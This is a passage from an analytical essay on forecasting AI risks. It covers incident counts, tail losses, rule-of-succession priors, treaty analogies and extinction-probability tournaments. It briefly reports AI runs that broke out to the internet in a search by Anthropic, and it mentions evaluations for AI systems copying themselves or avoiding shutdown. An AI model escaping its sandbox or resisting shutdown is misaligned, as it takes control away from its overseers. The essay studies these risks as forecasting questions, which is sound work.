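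Recent periods look quieter than they were because some incidents are discovered late. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied took an average of 170 days to be reported. If delays followed an exponential distribution with that average, about 22% of the incidents from the past 90 days would be on record by now, so two recorded incidents would imply about nine in total. Real delays are probably more uneven, with many incidents reported within a week and a few reported years later, so the right correction is likely smaller.

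Anthropic's search is a rare case where the number of runs is known as well as the number of break-ins. Three break-ins in 141,000 runs is about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6. At that rate, another 141,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one more break-in, but only if they were like the first ones. Most of the original runs may have had no route to the internet. If so, the rate among the exposed runs was far higher, and sealing the networks would bring the overall rate close to zero.

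### Small incidents and large losses

Insurers face the same problem with cyberattacks. They see plenty of small claims but can learn little from them about the chance of a loss that could bankrupt them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

Losses of this kind have a heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette (2010) found in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* that the chance of a data breach exposing more than *x* personal records falls roughly as *x*^(−0.7), so a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Because the exponent is below 1, the average loss does not converge as more data arrive, and the sum of all losses averages about 3.3 times the largest loss.

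Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents a year that each cost at least $1 million, and that the chance of a larger loss falls as a power of its size. The chance of at least one billion-dollar loss in a year depends on the exponent:

| Tail exponent | Share of incidents above $1 billion | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

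All three rows have the same number of incidents. Doubling that number would at most double the chance in the last column, while moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies it by more than 170. The count is the less important input, but it is the only one on which the AI databases have much data. If a forecaster estimated an exponent of 0.7 from the dollar losses of 12 incidents, the usual margin of error on that estimate would make the rate of billion-dollar losses uncertain by a factor of about 16 either way.

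Severe losses can also come from a different process than ordinary ones. Aviation insurers have long records of crashes and damaged aircraft, but they could not have used them to predict that about 400 leased aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, would be stranded in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Similarly, 179 of the 346 entries that Cybernews counted in the AI Incident Database for 2025 involve deepfakes. If deepfake scams doubled, the total would rise sharply, but the chance that an AI agent shuts down a hospital network would stay the same.

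Severity scores help a little. MIT publishes a version of the database in which a language model has rated the severity of each entry across 13 kinds of harm. Booth notes that this approach has not been fully validated. The scores can show whether serious entries are becoming more common, but estimates for losses larger than those on record, let alone for a catastrophe, still depend on judgment.

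### Can anyone forecast the count?

Few scored forecasts of AI incidents appear to be public, and the forecasting contests described earlier publish no separate score for them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents nascent, whereas researchers in aviation and epidemiology already use incident records to predict future cases.

The published totals allow one rough test of forecasting by extending the trend. Booth reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Continuing that trend from the 2024 total of 233 would have given about 350 for 2025, 3% below the AI Index's total of 362 and 1% above the Cybernews count. A forecast of no change would have been 36% below the AI Index's total. Another 50% rise from 362 would give about 540 for 2026.

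That is a good result for a trend line, but it covers one year of one series. It also forecasts how many cases the database will contain, which depends partly on how much of the Balkan press Atherton reads, so a regulator could not use it to determine whether chatbots had become more dangerous.

Testing the probability models would take longer. If the clustered model were right, its 42% forecast would beat the Poisson model's 63% by an average of 0.044 Brier points per quarter. Scores on yes-or-no questions vary so much by chance that it would take about 85 quarters, or 21 years, to detect that gap convincingly. Scoring forecasts of the number of incidents would be faster, as would tracking ten types of incident at once, provided they didn't all surge together.

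Forecasts of a first major incident are harder to score, because each such event happens only once. Someone who gave a 5% chance to an AI model hacking a real company by July 2026 may have been unlucky or badly wrong. To score such forecasts, researchers would need dated probabilities for many different firsts, such as the first AI-caused hospital shutdown or the first insurance payout above $100 million.

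Properly testing any of these forecasts would require records of when each event happened, when it was discovered, the amount of use and the size of the loss. It would also require copies of each database saved when people made their forecasts. Testing could start with California's first summary. A panel and a forecaster with a rate model could each write down now how many critical safety incidents they expect the state to report in 2027.

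## Events with no precedent

California's first summary will give forecasters some incidents to count, but other events that worry governments have never happened. There is no binding international limit on AI development, no government has ordered a general halt to the training of large models, and AI has not caused a catastrophe. The base rate for each event is 0%, and a planner who took that figure literally would never prepare for any of them.

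### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for events that have never happened.

Suppose an event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the outset. The probability of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long quiet record counts against high values of *p*. The forecast for next year is the average of all possible values, weighted by how well each one explains the record (the integrals run from 0 to 1):

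∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The same adjustment turned five EU delays out of five into 6/7. The chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

For AI, the answer depends on when the count of quiet years begins:

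| Counting from | Years without the event | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that founded AI research | 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2012, the image classifier AlexNet | 14 | 6% | 40% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 17% | 67% |

A year without the event is evidence only if the event could have happened that year. Governments had no reason to halt AI training in 1970, so the early decades tell us little about whether one will do so in 2027. This is a reason to start counting late, but with a late start the forecast comes mostly from the imaginary cases. Someone who started counting at the end of 2026 would have no years of data and would get 50%.

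### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to constrain the choice of prior in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive. He objects that Laplace's rule gives absurdly high probabilities at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year, and a forecast that ignores this is still too high decades later.

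Davidson therefore chooses the starting probability separately. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without success, the chance for next year is:

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* controls how quickly failures lower the forecast, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. When *v* is 1, the event has a 50% chance of happening within the first *N* − 1 years, so a forecaster can choose *N* by asking how long such events usually take to happen.

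For AGI, Davidson looked at ambitious goals that scientific fields had set themselves. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. A deliberately cautious reading, a 25% chance of success within a century, gives an *N* of 300. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. These are the resulting chances for 2027, with *v* set to 1:

| Counting from | Laplace (*N* = 2) | *N* = 100 | *N* = 300 | *N* = 1,000 |
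|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 2012 | 6% | 0.88% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| 2022 | 17% | 0.96% | 0.33% | 0.10% |

The starting date hardly matters when *N* is 300, but the choice of *N* changes the answer about tenfold. Davidson's method still relies on judgment, but he has moved that judgment to a question on which the history of other technologies has some bearing. He calls his own evidence from that history fairly weak.

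Davidson's overall estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It includes versions that count researchers' working years or growth in compute instead of calendar years. These versions give higher figures because both inputs are growing fast, so the coming decade contains many more attempts. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI already is. LEAP's experts, who could take that into account, gave answers in spring 2026 that implied about a 20% chance by 2039. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning in a field that grew gradually. The objection is fair for AGI but weaker for treaties, which have identifiable proposals and talks.

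### Treaties

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong developed a procedure called structured analogies for questions like these. People who know the subject list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is and note how it ended. Someone else then computes a forecast from the lists. In a 2007 test on eight real conflicts, experts who used the procedure picked the actual outcome 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who gave only their opinion.

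The usual analogies for an AI treaty are agreements on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

| Agreement | First proposal or warning | Formal talks | Signing | Years from proposal | Years from talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 10 | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1980 | 1993 | 25 | 13 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1974 | 1982 | 1987 | 13 | 5 |

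All three succeeded, so the table has the flaw that Kahneman would have introduced by counting only finished textbooks. Some efforts to add are:

- the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which deadlocked within about three years
- a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, which the UN General Assembly called for in 1993
- limits on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed at the UN since 2014

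The three successes took 48 years, counting from the first proposal, and the other three efforts have taken another 48. Three signings in 96 years is about 3% a year. Davidson's formula gives a similar rate. The median success took 13 years, so *N* is 14. UN Secretary-General António Guterres first called for AI rules in 2017, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. After nine years without an agreement, the formula gives 1/(14 + 9), or about 4% a year. A different list of failures would change these figures, but probably not raise them to 20%.

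On November 23, 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Each of the three treaties took at least three years to go from formal talks to signing, and formal talks on binding AI limits have not begun. Guterres's term ends on December 31, so a successor would have to see the plan through.

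A binding agreement with independent oversight by November 2027 looks no more than about 3% likely. A non-binding text with "framework" in its title is far more likely, since the UN General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote in 2024. A forecaster who doesn't check which of the two would count could be wrong by tens of percentage points.

The analogous cases also differ from AI in important ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas a limit on AI development would mainly bind the countries in the lead. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and they could sell substitutes. AI companies have no substitute to sell, and they disagree about whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press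 ahead, and that the agreement President Trump reached with executives in September relied mainly on self-regulation. These are all reasons to choose a figure below 3%.

The best argument for a higher figure is that AI is moving faster than any of these technologies did, and that disasters speed up diplomacy. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents. Guterres also wants countries to share information about serious AI incidents and near misses, so that part of his plan has a precedent. However, the convention came only after a disaster, and it did not limit any country's reactors.

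Governments have also ordered halts soon after accidents. Germany took its oldest reactors offline within days of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash. The closest case in AI is the block that Italy's data-protection authority placed on ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 over privacy. If the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 10%, and governments would order a halt in 30% of years with such an accident and 1% of years without one, the chance of a halt is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 4%. About three quarters of that comes from the accident scenario, so the forecaster should spend most of the effort on it.

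### Estimates of extinction by 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced the most careful set of numbers on AI catastrophe. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. These were the estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

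The median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause was 6% among experts in the various fields and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

Participants argued for months and earned money for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. Short-run accuracy can't settle who is right either, because it was uncorrelated with the long-run estimates. The next set of questions will provide more evidence when it resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

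The groups also differed in ways unrelated to their knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, and the experts who stayed may have been the most worried.

How the organizers ask the question may matter even more. When they asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. People may be more comfortable answering "one in a million" than giving a fraction of a percent. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, which is plausible but has not been tested on them.

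In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding didn't explain the disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100.

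The skeptics and the worried group disagreed about the comparison class. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Yudkowsky and Hanson had earlier argued over reference classes in the same way, and the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on this version of the debate. The groups' estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%, so a large part of their disagreement is about timing.

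### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of AI extinction. They hold that a government can legitimately limit people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, only if it gives them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability alone isn't enough, so forecasters would have to show how they got it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of AI extinction and reject all three.

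Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of similar drivers. Extinction by AI resembles nothing on record, and proposed comparisons such as the Industrial Revolution give no information about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that forecasts can help even without a clean reference class. She cites Metaculus forecasters, who put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on February 11, when some newspaper commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on February 24. But armies have invaded neighboring countries many times, and troops were visibly gathering at the border. The example therefore supports forecasting unusual events, which are very different from events with no precedent.

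Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid because small impacts are common, and physics relates their frequency to that of large ones. Nobody has an equivalent model of AI. Hickman accepts that the asteroid estimate is better supported, but argues that a policymaker dividing money among threats should find many speculative arguments about a large risk more useful than one solid argument about a tiny risk. She may be right about where to direct research money, but her argument doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

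Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates based on personal judgment, noting that the 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates is more than 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters', and that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. Hickman replies that we should expect people with different information and assumptions to disagree, and that changes in a group's estimate over time are informative even when its level isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger. Pooling won't make the estimates reliable, because most of the errors probably come from a few shared assumptions.

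A good track record can substitute for an explanation in geopolitical forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no feasible record could expose someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions to identify the better forecaster by Brier score with 95% confidence.

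The figure of a trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events below 1%, and roughly 80,000 questions would be needed. If the organizers ask only about events below 1%, the number falls to about 800. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at estimating the chance of plane crashes or bank failures may not carry over to human extinction caused by AI.

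Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the extinction estimates are too high. They reason that people who believe AI will change the world become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also heavily penalizes forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that happens, which encourages them to avoid very low estimates. But the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress in the same tournament, and a bias toward "nothing will change" would make extinction estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons to think the estimates are too low because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but that is a political position and doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high.

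The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how governments would use risk estimates. Even a 1% risk, multiplied by billions of deaths, makes almost any policy look worthwhile, so a small error in the estimate could justify drastic measures. They recommend policies that help across the whole range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on the essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

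How much the disagreement matters depends on the price of the policy. Suppose a $10 billion safety program would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction, in a world of 8 billion people:

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | 2.4 million | about $4,200 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | about $33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 80 | $125 million |

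American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million, so the program's benefits easily exceed its costs at either median, but not at one in a million. The break-even point is around 1 in 100,000. For a program this cheap, the disagreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't affect the decision, but it would matter if both groups' estimates were too high by a factor of several hundred. The odds-versus-percentages result is a reason to take that possibility seriously. A halt to AI development would cost far more, so the choice between 0.38% and 3% could decide whether it is justified. So could the "one hundredth", which is also a guess. The tournament's figures can support cheap precautions, but they are too weak to justify a halt on their own.

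### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. Forecasters usually answer in pairs, once assuming that the nearer event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. The two answers have to average out to the original forecast, weighted by the chance of the nearer event:

P(catastrophe) = P(sign) × P(catastrophe if sign) + P(no sign) × P(catastrophe if no sign)

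In an example from the follow-up study, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and names a development that is 20% likely by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two estimates average 25%. Because the participant has said in advance what would change the forecast and by how much, people can learn something before 2100. A question's value depends on how far each answer would move the forecast and how likely that answer is. This question is worth about 5% as much as learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

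Good questions of this kind are hard to find. Karger and colleagues, writing on existential risk in 2022, contrast a chain that starts with AI's skill at software engineering with one that starts with the Red Sox winning the World Series, which has no bearing on AI. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes 75 questions that came from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change the probability they gave to extinction by 2100. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

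Even the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, had only 6.3% of the maximum value. The best popular question had 0.28%. In the debate between skeptics and worried participants, one of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown, in an AI system by 2030. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. These figures also rely on people's predictions of their own future opinions, which nobody can check until around 2030.

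The method suits treaties and halts better, because their intermediate steps are public and come sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed LEAP's panelists in 2026 on when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, a likely step toward a halt. The next UN dialogue on AI governance meets in New York in May 2027, so a planner forecasting a treaty could ask whether governments will open formal talks on binding limits by the end of that year.

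Suppose a panel puts the chance that talks open at 10%, and the chance of a signed treaty by 2032 at 30% if they open and 3% if they don't. The forecast for a treaty is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 5.7%. On January 1, 2028, the planner should raise the forecast to 30% if talks have opened or lower it to 3% if they haven't.
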